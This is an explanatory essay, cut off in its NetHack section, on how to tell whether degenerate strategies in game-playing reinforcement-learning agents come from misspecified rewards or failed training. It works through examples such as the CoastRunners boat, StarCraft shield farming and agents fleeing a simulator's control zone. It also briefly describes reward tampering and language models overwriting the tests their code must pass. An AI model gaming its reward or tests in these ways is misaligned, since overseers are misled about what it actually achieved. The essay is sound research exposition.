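# Degenerate strategies in game-playing agents: misspecified goals or failed optimisation?

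## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts, receives a number rating what it did, and adjusts itself to collect a higher total. Researchers have long tested the method on games, because a game has a built-in score and a computer can replay it millions of times. Some of the resulting agents have beaten world champions, but others have settled on ways of playing that no designer wanted. It is often unclear whether the designer rewarded the wrong behaviour or training failed to find the right one.

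Degenerate strategies can look alike whether they score well or badly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that it scored higher than is normally possible by finishing the course. In the Atari version of Tennis, agents learned to stand on the court and never serve. This scored zero points, well below the roughly 24 that the score archive *Atari Games on Atari 2600 Tennis* lists for later agents.

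Someone watching both games without seeing the scores could not tell that the cases differ. Fixing the boat's behaviour requires a better reward, while fixing the tennis player's may only require better training.

### How an agent learns a game

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen, and chooses an action. It then receives the next observation and a reward, a single number that may be zero or negative. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, usually a neural network, and an episode is one playthrough from start to finish. The usual set-up for Atari games comes from *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which gave agents 18 joystick actions and, in most games, defined the reward as the change in score between frames. The paper's own test agents acted 12 times a second for up to five minutes,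 or up to 3,600 decisions per episode.

Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step $t$ onward as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. Over long delays the same factor is brutal: after 1,000 steps the reward counts as roughly 0.00004. As a rule of thumb, $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ gives the agent a horizon of about $T$ steps.

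Atari researchers commonly train an agent on the discounted return and then judge it by its undiscounted score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally score better when trained this way. "The return" can therefore refer to two different numbers, which may rank strategies differently.

The return of an episode does not reveal which of its thousands of actions earned it. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment. One widespread approach is to estimate, for each situation $s$ and action $a$, the return $Q(s,a)$ that the agent can expect after taking $a$ in $s$. After every step the learning algorithm moves its estimate toward

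$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$. In the simplest version, news of a distant reward travels backward one decision at a time.

Murphy illustrates the effect of discounting with a corridor of three squares and a reward of 1 just beyond the lower end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping down is worth 1 from the last square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the first, so the agent walks straight to the goal. With $\gamma = 0$, stepping down has value only from the last square, and elsewhere the agent has no reason to prefer either direction. With $\gamma = 1$, moving up from the middle square is worth as much as moving down, because the agent can turn round later and still receive the full reward.

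An agent improves its estimates only for actions it tries, and trying actions of unknown value is called exploration. In the simplest method, the agent usually takes the action that currently looks best, but with some small probability it takes a random one. This works badly when a reward requires a long sequence of correct moves. With 18 actions available, the chance of hitting one particular five-action sequence at random is about one in 1.9 million. Random play can also mislead the agent. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) traces the refusal to serve in Tennis to random play, which loses far more points than it wins, so doing nothing looks like an improvement.

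Doing nothing may then be a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves although a quite different policy would earn more. *A New Challenge* (2020) describes a plain example from the board game Tetris Link. Agents that trained only against themselves soon played the same game over and over, and the reward per episode stopped moving. The researchers responded by training five different agents against one another in random order, and left the reward alone. (A flat reward curve is only a symptom, of course. The curve is just as flat when the agent has found the best policy there is.)

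### Long games and stand-in rewards

All of this gets harder in long games, where an agent makes thousands of decisions before the result is known. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) counts about 20,000 steps in a match of Dota 2, a team battle game, against some 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. By Murphy's rule of thumb, an agent needs a discount factor near 0.99995 to take the final result into account from the opening minute. Even then, if only winning is rewarded, the reward is zero at every step but the last, and a beginner that always loses gets no sign of how to improve. Murphy calls this sparse reward and treats it as a separate problem from a faulty reward, because a reward function can be entirely correct and still be hard to optimise.

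Designers therefore tend to reward something else. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that experts usually replace the true measure of success, say 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with a denser reward that they arrive at through ad hoc trial and error. Berner and colleagues wanted their agent to win, but the reward they maximised also counted events such as characters dying and resources collected, and they report that these extra signals were important for successful training.

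The easiest stand-in to use is the game's own score, a proxy reward that the designer doesn't have to create. But Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal.

The other common stand-in is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. Murphy's example is a soccer agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it, let go and touch it again rather than try to win. One form of shaping avoids this. Assign each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, a rough guess at how promising it is, and pay the agent

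$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on each move from $s$ to $s'$. Summed over an episode of $T$ steps with discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, and what remains is $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is zero once the game is over, only the starting term is left. It is the same for every policy, so the bonus cannot make a worse policy overtake a better one. Bonuses that designers pick by feel carry no such guarantee.

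In a long game, a reward given only for winning is hard to misspecify but also hard to learn from. A dense proxy makes learning easier, but it gives the agent more ways to score without playing properly.

### Three diagnoses

A degenerate strategy is a stable, usually repetitive or passive way of playing that neglects the evident aim of the game. Bellemare and colleagues used the word "degenerate" for a Tennis agent that could prolong an episode forever by refusing to serve. The definition covers only behaviour, whatever its cause. It excludes play that is merely strange, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and helped to win the game.

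Some cases are borderline. The simulated tennis player in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) relies mostly on blocked returns and defensive lobs, which no professional would do, and wins 98% of its matches. Whether this strategy is degenerate depends on whether the aim was to win or to play something like human tennis.

The boat is a case of misspecification, in which the written objective gives the unwanted strategy a return at least as high as that of intended play. The written objective is the reward the learning algorithm actually receives, which may differ from the game's score. Many Atari agents train on rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1, and in Bowling this misspecifies the objective even though the game's scoring is fine. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that a perfect run of strikes brings one reward of 300, which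 clipping cuts to 1, so the agent earns more by knocking pins down one at a time and learns to avoid strikes.

If the objective is at fault, the remedy is to change what earns reward, and better training should not help and may well hurt. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unwanted solution that a poorer one would miss. An agent that starts from skilled human play should also drift away from it if the unwanted strategy earns strictly more reward and training can find it.

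In an optimisation failure, the written objective already favours intended play, but training did not produce it. The agent may never have tried the right actions, may have failed to connect them with a reward that came much later, or may have got stuck in a local optimum. Changes to training, such as more exploration, demonstrations of good play, a wider range of opponents or a better algorithm, should then raise the return and remove the degenerate strategy without any change to the reward. An agent that starts from skilled play should mostly keep it.

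Goal misgeneralisation becomes visible only when the agent's situation changes from training. If an agent trains on levels where a coin always lies at the far right end, running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward, so training does not distinguish between them. When the coin is moved, an agent that learned to run right will run competently past it. The reward was sound and the agent collected plenty of it, so neither correcting the reward nor practising more on the same levels would fix the fault. Training on levels where running right does not lead to the coin might. The agent's behaviour in training distinguishes this diagnosis from the other two. If the agent already played degenerately in the situations it trained on, and earned little there, it did not learn a goal that happened to earn reward in training.

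Real cases can mix causes. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* lists five plausible causes for its tennis player's lobbing. One is the reward, which penalises lost points heavily and rewards won points only moderately. Three concern the simulation, where long rallies do not tire players, court position does not matter and opponents never adapt to a repeated pattern. The fifth concerns training, where the network's value estimates favour actions whose rewards vary little. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, which would make four of the five causes misspecification. The list does not establish how much each cause contributed. Finding out would require measuring how well attacking play scores under the same reward, in the same simulator.

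It also doesn't follow that the reward was misspecified just because changing it fixed the behaviour. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the two-player version of Atari Tennis describes a one-point penalty for any player who fails to serve within three seconds, which is meant to prevent endless stalling. A player who would lose the rally anyway earned more reward by stalling, and for that player the penalty corrects the objective. But the same penalty might also prompt an agent to play when it could have won but had never learned how. In that case, changing the reward would have fixed a failure of optimisation, as reward shaping does whenever it succeeds on a sparse but correct reward.

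### What "reward hacking" means

Most people call these cases reward hacking, a term that several definitions restrict to behaviour caused by a flawed reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define it as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Krakovna and colleagues define the near-synonym specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they attribute it to misspecification "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". Both definitions fit the boat, but applying them to the tennis player that will not serve would mean assuming a defect in the reward that nobody has shown.

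Looser usage makes that mistake more likely. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* opens with the boat and the remark that "you kind of know it when you see it". This is doubtful for degenerate strategies, because an observer sees the behaviour, which is the same under the competing diagnoses.

Two further senses are in use. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, discuss an agent that short-circuits the reward signal, as if a player were to edit the scoreboard. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering. The other sense comes from work on language models. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a misspecified training reward from task gaming, where a model cheats on a task given to it in words, for instance by overwriting the tests its code is supposed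 to pass. A reader can see task gaming in a single transcript, but has to know which reward the model trained on to recognise exploitation of that reward. The essay argues that the two often but not always coincide, and that a model can learn task gaming without a flawed reward having reinforced it. In that case, repairing the reward would not address the cause.

For diagnosis, it is useful to define reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in the narrow sense of earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The essay recommends a similar definition. The circling boat fits this definition, but the tennis player that never serves does not, because its reward is not high.

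## What the theory says about telling the two explanations apart

Whether the reward or the training is at fault depends on whether the degenerate strategy earns at least as much of the written reward, on average, as intended play. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the written reward $R$, and call the degenerate strategy $\pi_d$ and intended play $\pi_i$. Misspecification means $J_R(\pi_d) \ge J_R(\pi_i)$, and optimisation failure means $J_R(\pi_d) < J_R(\pi_i)$.

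This return comparison requires no knowledge of how the agent learned, only running both strategies through the same scoring code and adding up the rewards. One policy that plays properly and reliably outscores the degenerate strategy is enough to blame the training, but blaming the reward requires showing that the degenerate strategy matches the best proper play, not just that it outscores a mediocre player.

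The comparison also covers only the strategies that someone thought to compare. A degenerate strategy may score below intended play while another unwanted strategy scores above both, in which case better training would take the agent past intended play to something worse. Skalse and colleagues cite a case from Half-Cheetah, a standard task in which a simulated animal learns to run. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found a cartwheeling motion that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. The gaits seen until then were far from optimal, so their ordinary look was not evidence that they earned the most reward.

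*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds the same distinction into a set of small test games. Each has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance measure that captures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a game a robustness problem if the two agree and a specification problem if they differ. They point out that an agent earns more reward by overcoming a robustness problem, so training pushes it towards the solution, whereas a faulty reward creates no incentive to correct the fault.

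### A race that pays no better than dithering

One of these games, Boat Race, reduces the CoastRunners problem to a track of eight cells around a block of wall. The four cells between the corners carry arrows pointing clockwise. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves one cell at a time for 100 steps. According to the published code, DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, the agent loses 1 point on every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow. The hidden measure counts clockwise progress and subtracts anticlockwise progress.

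A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$ points, or 0.5 a step. The agent can also step onto the first arrow, step back and repeat. Each repetition takes two steps and earns $3 - 2 = 1$ point, also 0.5 a step. Both strategies earn 50 points over the whole episode, and no strategy earns more. The hidden measure gives 100 for completing laps and 0 for stepping back and forth.

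The tie also holds for any discount factor, because racing and dithering produce the same rewards in the same order (+2, −1, +2, −1 and so on).

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on the game: A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action. They trained each for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to earn high reward and dithered instead of completing the race.

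The objective is at fault under the return comparison, since dithering earns at least as much as racing. But a tie gives the agent no reason to prefer dithering, so something about learning must have led the agent to dither. The order in which it discovers things is a likely cause. The agent soon learns that stepping right from the starting corner earns reward. Stepping back to that corner then leads somewhere it already values, while continuing to the next corner leads somewhere it has yet to explore. The learning process may therefore explain why these agents dithered, but it would be odd to call this a failure of optimisation, because even an ideal optimiser would have scored no more than 50 points.

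### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimise at all. They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The tie in Boat Race doesn't qualify because both inequalities are strict, but a small change turns it into a reversal. A boat that races but wastes two steps bumping into the wall still completes twelve laps and earns 47 points, while the ditherer completes none and earns 50.

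Their main result is that this is the normal state of affairs. If an agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities it likes, two rewards can avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that returns are linear. Write $F_\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Then

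$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a),$$

and an agent that mixes two policies gets the same mixture of their returns.

The proof is short for agents that may choose a policy at random before the game and then stick to it. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives all policies the same return. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Let the agent play the best one with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the return under each reward rises from the lowest possible to the highest. Any policy $\pi$ therefore has the same return as the mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$ under the first reward and at some $\lambda = \beta$ under the second. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than $\pi$ under the first reward and lower under the second. Unhackability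 rules this out, and the same argument works if $\alpha$ is larger. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents that make a new choice in each situation. It holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

Safe proxies do exist if the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice that earns more reward leaves the owner worse off. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe because the robot then earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Small changes in what the owner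 wants can matter too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, equal reward for each room favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen, worth 3.

Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about how training moves from one policy to the next because, they argue, deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and often ends at suboptimal policies. They ask only whether a reversal exists anywhere, even if it involves policies that no learning algorithm would ever reach, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

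This seriously limits the theory's use in diagnosis, because if practically every proxy is hackable, finding that a game's score is hackable reveals almost nothing about why a particular agent plays badly. The score in Atari Tennis is presumably hackable as a stand-in for good tennis, yet the agents that did not serve scored far less than they would have by playing properly. Settling such a case requires comparing the returns of the actual strategies.

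### Bonuses that cannot pay for going in circles

The theory gives a much stronger answer for one family of proxies. The safe shaping bonus described earlier, which has the form $F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, is called potential-based. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding bonuses of this form to a reward leaves its optimal policies unchanged. They also traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses of other forms. Leike and colleagues remark that one way to understand the fault in Boat Race is that its reward is not potential-based.

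Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe such a bug in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride to a particular place. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and they noted that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

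Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, reduces the problem to a row of four squares with a goal at the end. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A bicycle that rolls forward one square and back again now earns $(3 - 1) - 1 = 1$ point, as does the boat that goes back and forth. Without discounting or a time limit, the bicycle can repeat this until it has earned more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

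If the four squares now have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, moving forward still earns a bonus of 3, but moving back loses 3, so the round trip comes to $(3 - 1) + (-3 - 1) = -2$. The bonus still encourages the agent to move forward, but going in circles now lowers its total reward.

In general, the bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps cancel down to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, as the earlier discussion of shaping showed. The first term vanishes if the game ends at potential zero, and it shrinks towards zero if the game never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1. Either way, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

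$$J_{R+F}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The bonus therefore leaves the return comparison unchanged, so it preserves the ranking of bad policies as well as good ones. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that any bonus that preserves the optimal policies for every reward it is added to also preserves the whole ranking.

Without discounting, loops earn nothing, and *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives this as the original motivation for the method. With discounting, a loop of $k$ steps that begins and ends in $s$ earns $(\gamma^k - 1)\Phi(s)$, which is positive if the potential is negative. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent is in a spot with potential −10, standing still earns it $-9 + 10 = 1$ point a step. This is consistent with the theorem, because the agent gains no advantage by waiting. Standing still for ever earns a discounted total of 10, and finishing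 the game immediately earns the same 10 at once.

The theorem also supplies a test. A potential-based bonus changes what the agent receives without changing which strategies are better, so it can only affect learning. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Murphy notes that the proof covers learners that store a separate value for each situation, so it doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks. Still, if a potential-based bonus turns a degenerate player into a proper one, the original reward must have ranked proper play at least as high as degenerate play. Unless the two were tied, the fault lay in training.

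A negative result is much less informative. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit of a shaping bonus depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the size of the game's own rewards. The bonus may fail to help because it is poorly matched to them.

Such a bonus also cannot repair a misspecified reward, because it preserves the reward's faulty ranking of strategies. In Boat Race, if the designer replaced the arrow rewards with a bonus from a potential that depends on the boat's position, a full lap would earn nothing (ignoring discounting) because it ends where it began, and the agent would have no reason to move. Deducting 3 points for backing off an arrow does work. A lap still earns 4 points, but moving onto an arrow and back off it now loses 2 points each time. This rule is deliberately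 not based on a potential over position, because correcting a misspecified objective means changing which strategy scores highest.

Long games can easily violate the guarantee's conditions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the guarantee for problems that never end or that end in a final state the agent cannot leave. Many training set-ups cut the episode off after a fixed number of steps, $H$. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that the term $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ then remains in the return, so the agent gains by being in a state with high potential when time runs out. The ranking of two policies is preserved only if the gap between their true returns exceeds the difference in this term. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a thousand steps the term is negligible, but without discounting the agent receives it in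 full.

The classical guarantee also assumes that the designer keeps the potential fixed, whereas many current methods revise their bonuses as the agent learns, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the game, any bonus that lacks the potential-based form may lead to worse policies. Such a bonus is not always harmful, and comparing returns is again the way to tell whether it is in a given game.

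### Paying for the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that in some environments even a tiny amount of the wrong bonus is enough to do damage. The paper studies rewards that confuse how good a situation is in itself with how useful it is for reaching a better one.

Their example has three places: a waiting area, a stepping stone and a goal. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the waiting area reaches the stepping stone with a small probability $\varepsilon$. It can then stay there or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting area. The reward is 0 in the waiting area, $-1$ on the stepping stone and a large amount $M$ at the goal. The designer wants the highest average reward per step, which an agent achieves by always moving on.

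With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them waiting, and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a step. Suppose the designer, wanting to encourage progress, awards 5 points for being on the stepping stone instead of deducting 1. Going round then earns 105 points in 102 steps, or 1.03 a step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 a step. An agent that maximises this proxy stays there for ever and loses 1 point a step under the true reward, the worst result possible in this environment. Any award above 0.99 points, less than a hundredth of the prize, would have the same effect.

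Marklund and colleagues state the general result in terms of the value $V_*(s)$, which measures how much more than the long-run average an optimal agent can expect to collect from situation $s$ onward. Up to scaling and adding a constant, their proxy is

$$\hat r = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion between the two. They prove that for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, however small, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of about 0.02 will do. The stepping stone's value lies 97 points above the waiting area's, almost as far as the goal's 99, so even a 2% share of it outweighs the cost of standing there.

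Rewards learned from people can accidentally contain this confusion. Researchers often ask people which of two short stretches of play they prefer, and assume that people judge only the reward earned within each stretch. If people also consider what is likely to follow, researchers can mistake value for reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, and unlimited data connect all the situations, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant. With this learned reward, a prize barely above 1 point is enough to keep the agent on the stepping stone in the three-place example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

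They identify an environment as vulnerable if the agent cannot return often to high-reward places but can linger in low-reward places on the way to something good. Long games often have both features, since a level ends once and its intermediate steps may be repeatable. Their example is an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge on a learned reward and stayed at the top of a ladder on the route to a key. The theorem covers only the three-place example, and they expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for real settings.

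Klassen points out that the ideal potential for potential-based shaping is the optimal value function itself, because the shaped problem then becomes easy to learn. A designer can harmlessly use this knowledge of how promising each situation is as a potential, which rewards the agent for improving its situation and penalises it for slipping back. Using the same knowledge directly as a reward can be ruinous, because the agent is then rewarded again at every step it stays put.

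### When the discount factor creates the loop

So far the reward has decided which strategy comes out ahead. In a long game the discount factor can decide it too, even when the score favours proper play. Imagine a game in which an agent can circle for ever and collect 1 point every 10 steps, or play properly and finish at step 2,000 with a prize of 5,000 points and nothing before it. The discounted value of circling is

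$$\gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \gamma^{30} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1 - \gamma^{10}},$$

and that of the prize is $5{,}000\,\gamma^{2000}$.

| Discount factor | Circling for ever | Prize at step 2,000 | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 0.00001 | circling |
| 0.999 | 99 | 676 | prize |
| 0.9999 | 999 | 4,094 | prize |
| 0.99999 | 9,999 | 4,901 | circling |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting, the prize would have to be worth about five billion points for finishing the game to yield a higher return than circling. An agent that circles in this case has found the best policy for its training objective, and no amount of exploration will find a better one.

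In the last row, a more patient agent goes back to circling because an endless supply of points eventually outweighs any single prize. The agent prefers the prize only for discount factors between about 0.9976 and 0.99998. This return to circling disappears if the game has a time limit. With a limit of 10,000 steps and no discounting, circling earns 1,000 points and the prize is worth 5,000.

In the version with the time limit, proper play earns the higher score, but circling earns the higher discounted return for an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99. Whether this counts as misspecification depends on whether the discount factor belongs to the goal or to the optimiser, and papers differ on this. Skalse and colleagues include the discount factor in their definition of the return, as part of the problem the agent has to solve. On that view, circling is optimal and the objective is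 at fault. Leike and colleagues use no discounting in their environments. They train their agents with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, but describe this as "an optimization trick" that keeps the value estimates from diverging. On that view, the agent earns 4,000 points less than it could have, and training is at fault.

The second view better describes what the designer wants. A designer who picks a discount factor of 0.99 to keep training stable doesn't mean to make a 5,000-point prize worthless because it comes at step 2,000, though one who really does prefer early points has specified the goal correctly. But the first view better predicts what will happen. With the discount factor fixed at 0.99, a stronger algorithm will circle more reliably, and an agent that starts from skilled human play should drift away from it. Treating the circling as an ordinary optimisation failure and adding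 more exploration or demonstrations would not fix it.

It therefore makes sense to compare returns twice, once with the discount factor used in training and once with the score by which people judge the agent. If the degenerate strategy scores lower both times, training failed to find a better strategy under its own objective. If it scores higher both times, the reward needs changing. If it scores higher only with the training discount factor, the scoring rules can stay as they are, and the designer should raise the discount factor or make the reward arrive sooner, for instance with a potential-based bonus computed for the undiscounted game.

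That last suggestion can change the ranking, because the theorem guarantees that a bonus preserves it only if the $\gamma$ in the bonus matches the one in the return. A bonus of $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ leaves the ranking unchanged without discounting, but can change it for an agent that discounts at 0.99. The change is intended here, because the bonus rewards the agent for progress long before it receives the prize, and so makes the discounted objective agree better with the score.

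The discount explanation can also be tested in the game by changing where the agent starts training. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth 9.5 points wherever the agent is, while the prize is worth more as the agent approaches it. The two are equal about 620 steps before the end. If the discount factor is responsible, then with the same reward, an agent trained from starting points closer than that should learn to finish the game, and one trained only from further back should learn to circle.

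## Reported cases from training runs

Published accounts of misbehaving game agents usually indicate roughly what the degenerate strategy earned, but not what intended play would have earned under the same reward. The scoring rules sometimes let us estimate the second figure, and several well-known cases look different when we do.

### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI included the boat-racing game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark and trained an agent on the game's score. Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would still reflect racing. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, timing its circles to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the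 wrong way along the track.

OpenAI reports that the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players, and states that completing the course in the normal way cannot produce such a score. The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so their scores say little about how many points a boat could collect on its way to the finish. A diagnosis of misspecification depends on that maximum. OpenAI's claim about it is plausible because the targets in the lagoon keep reappearing, but OpenAI published no figures to support it. The standard example of a faulty reward therefore rests on a measured score for the agent and an assertion, by people who knew the game well, about the score possible in normal play.

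*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, suggests that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the track had no lagoon or the targets were in slightly different places. The same scoring rule can therefore be sound on one map and faulty on another, so a designer cannot find the fault by reading the rule alone.

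OpenAI proposed three fixes: letting the agent imitate human racers, having people rate its episodes, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It did not report testing any of them on CoastRunners.

### Two loopholes in StarCraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, and running out of time counts as a defeat. By default, the agents receive a shaped reward for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning.

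Damage to shields also earns reward, and the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's armies, grow back when nobody hits them. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. Instead of killing Protoss enemies when they could, the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again. The developers later patched the exploit, but the published account does not explain how.

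Samvelyan did not report returns, but the scoring rules allow an estimate. According to *Shapley Machine* (2025), which uses the benchmark, a team earns points for damage, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for a victory. In a battle against five Zealots, Protoss soldiers with 100 points of health and 50 of shield each, a clean victory earns 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning, or 1,000 in total. (The benchmark rescales this to 20, which does not affect the comparison.) If the team instead strips the last Zealot's shield repeatedly until time runs out, without ever damaging its health, it gives up 100 points for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the victory. It then has to strip the regrown shield seven times to earn more than a clean victory.

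But the team can strip the shield once more and still win, which earns it 1,050 points. Ignoring discounting, the best plan under these rules is to keep the last enemy alive until shortly before the time limit and then kill it. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the benchmark, confirms that returns can exceed the nominal maximum of 20 because health and shields regenerate. The reward is therefore misspecified for a designer who wants quick victories, but it still strongly rewards winning eventually. Agents that farmed shields until time ran out would have failed both to play as intended and to maximise the reward.

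The other loophole appeared in experiments without reward shaping. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well, but the researchers then looked at the agents' behaviour. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle fairly competently for them. The developers changed the boundary so that this no longer happened.

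The benchmark's unshaped reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the return depends only on how often the team wins. Suppose the built-in AI would win 70% of these battles and a well-coordinated team of agents could win 95%. Running away would then have a return of 0.4 and fighting a return of 0.9. By the return comparison, this would be an optimisation failure, even though the agents were exploiting a hole in the simulator. If the built-in AI wins as often as any team could, the goal was misspecified. Foerster's account gives neither win rate. Dharna and colleagues are surely right that leaving the area is easier than learning to coordinate, but ease affects which strategy training finds first, and the easier strategy may still earn less.

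### Hiding upstairs in NetHack

In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must get through around 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and escape with it. Death is permanent, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that ranked programs by number of wins, then median score, then mean score. No program came close to winning, so the scores decided the ranking. Several teams kept their characters on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. Dharna and colleagues present this as a failure of the score, which the agents successfully optimised while neglecting the real goal.

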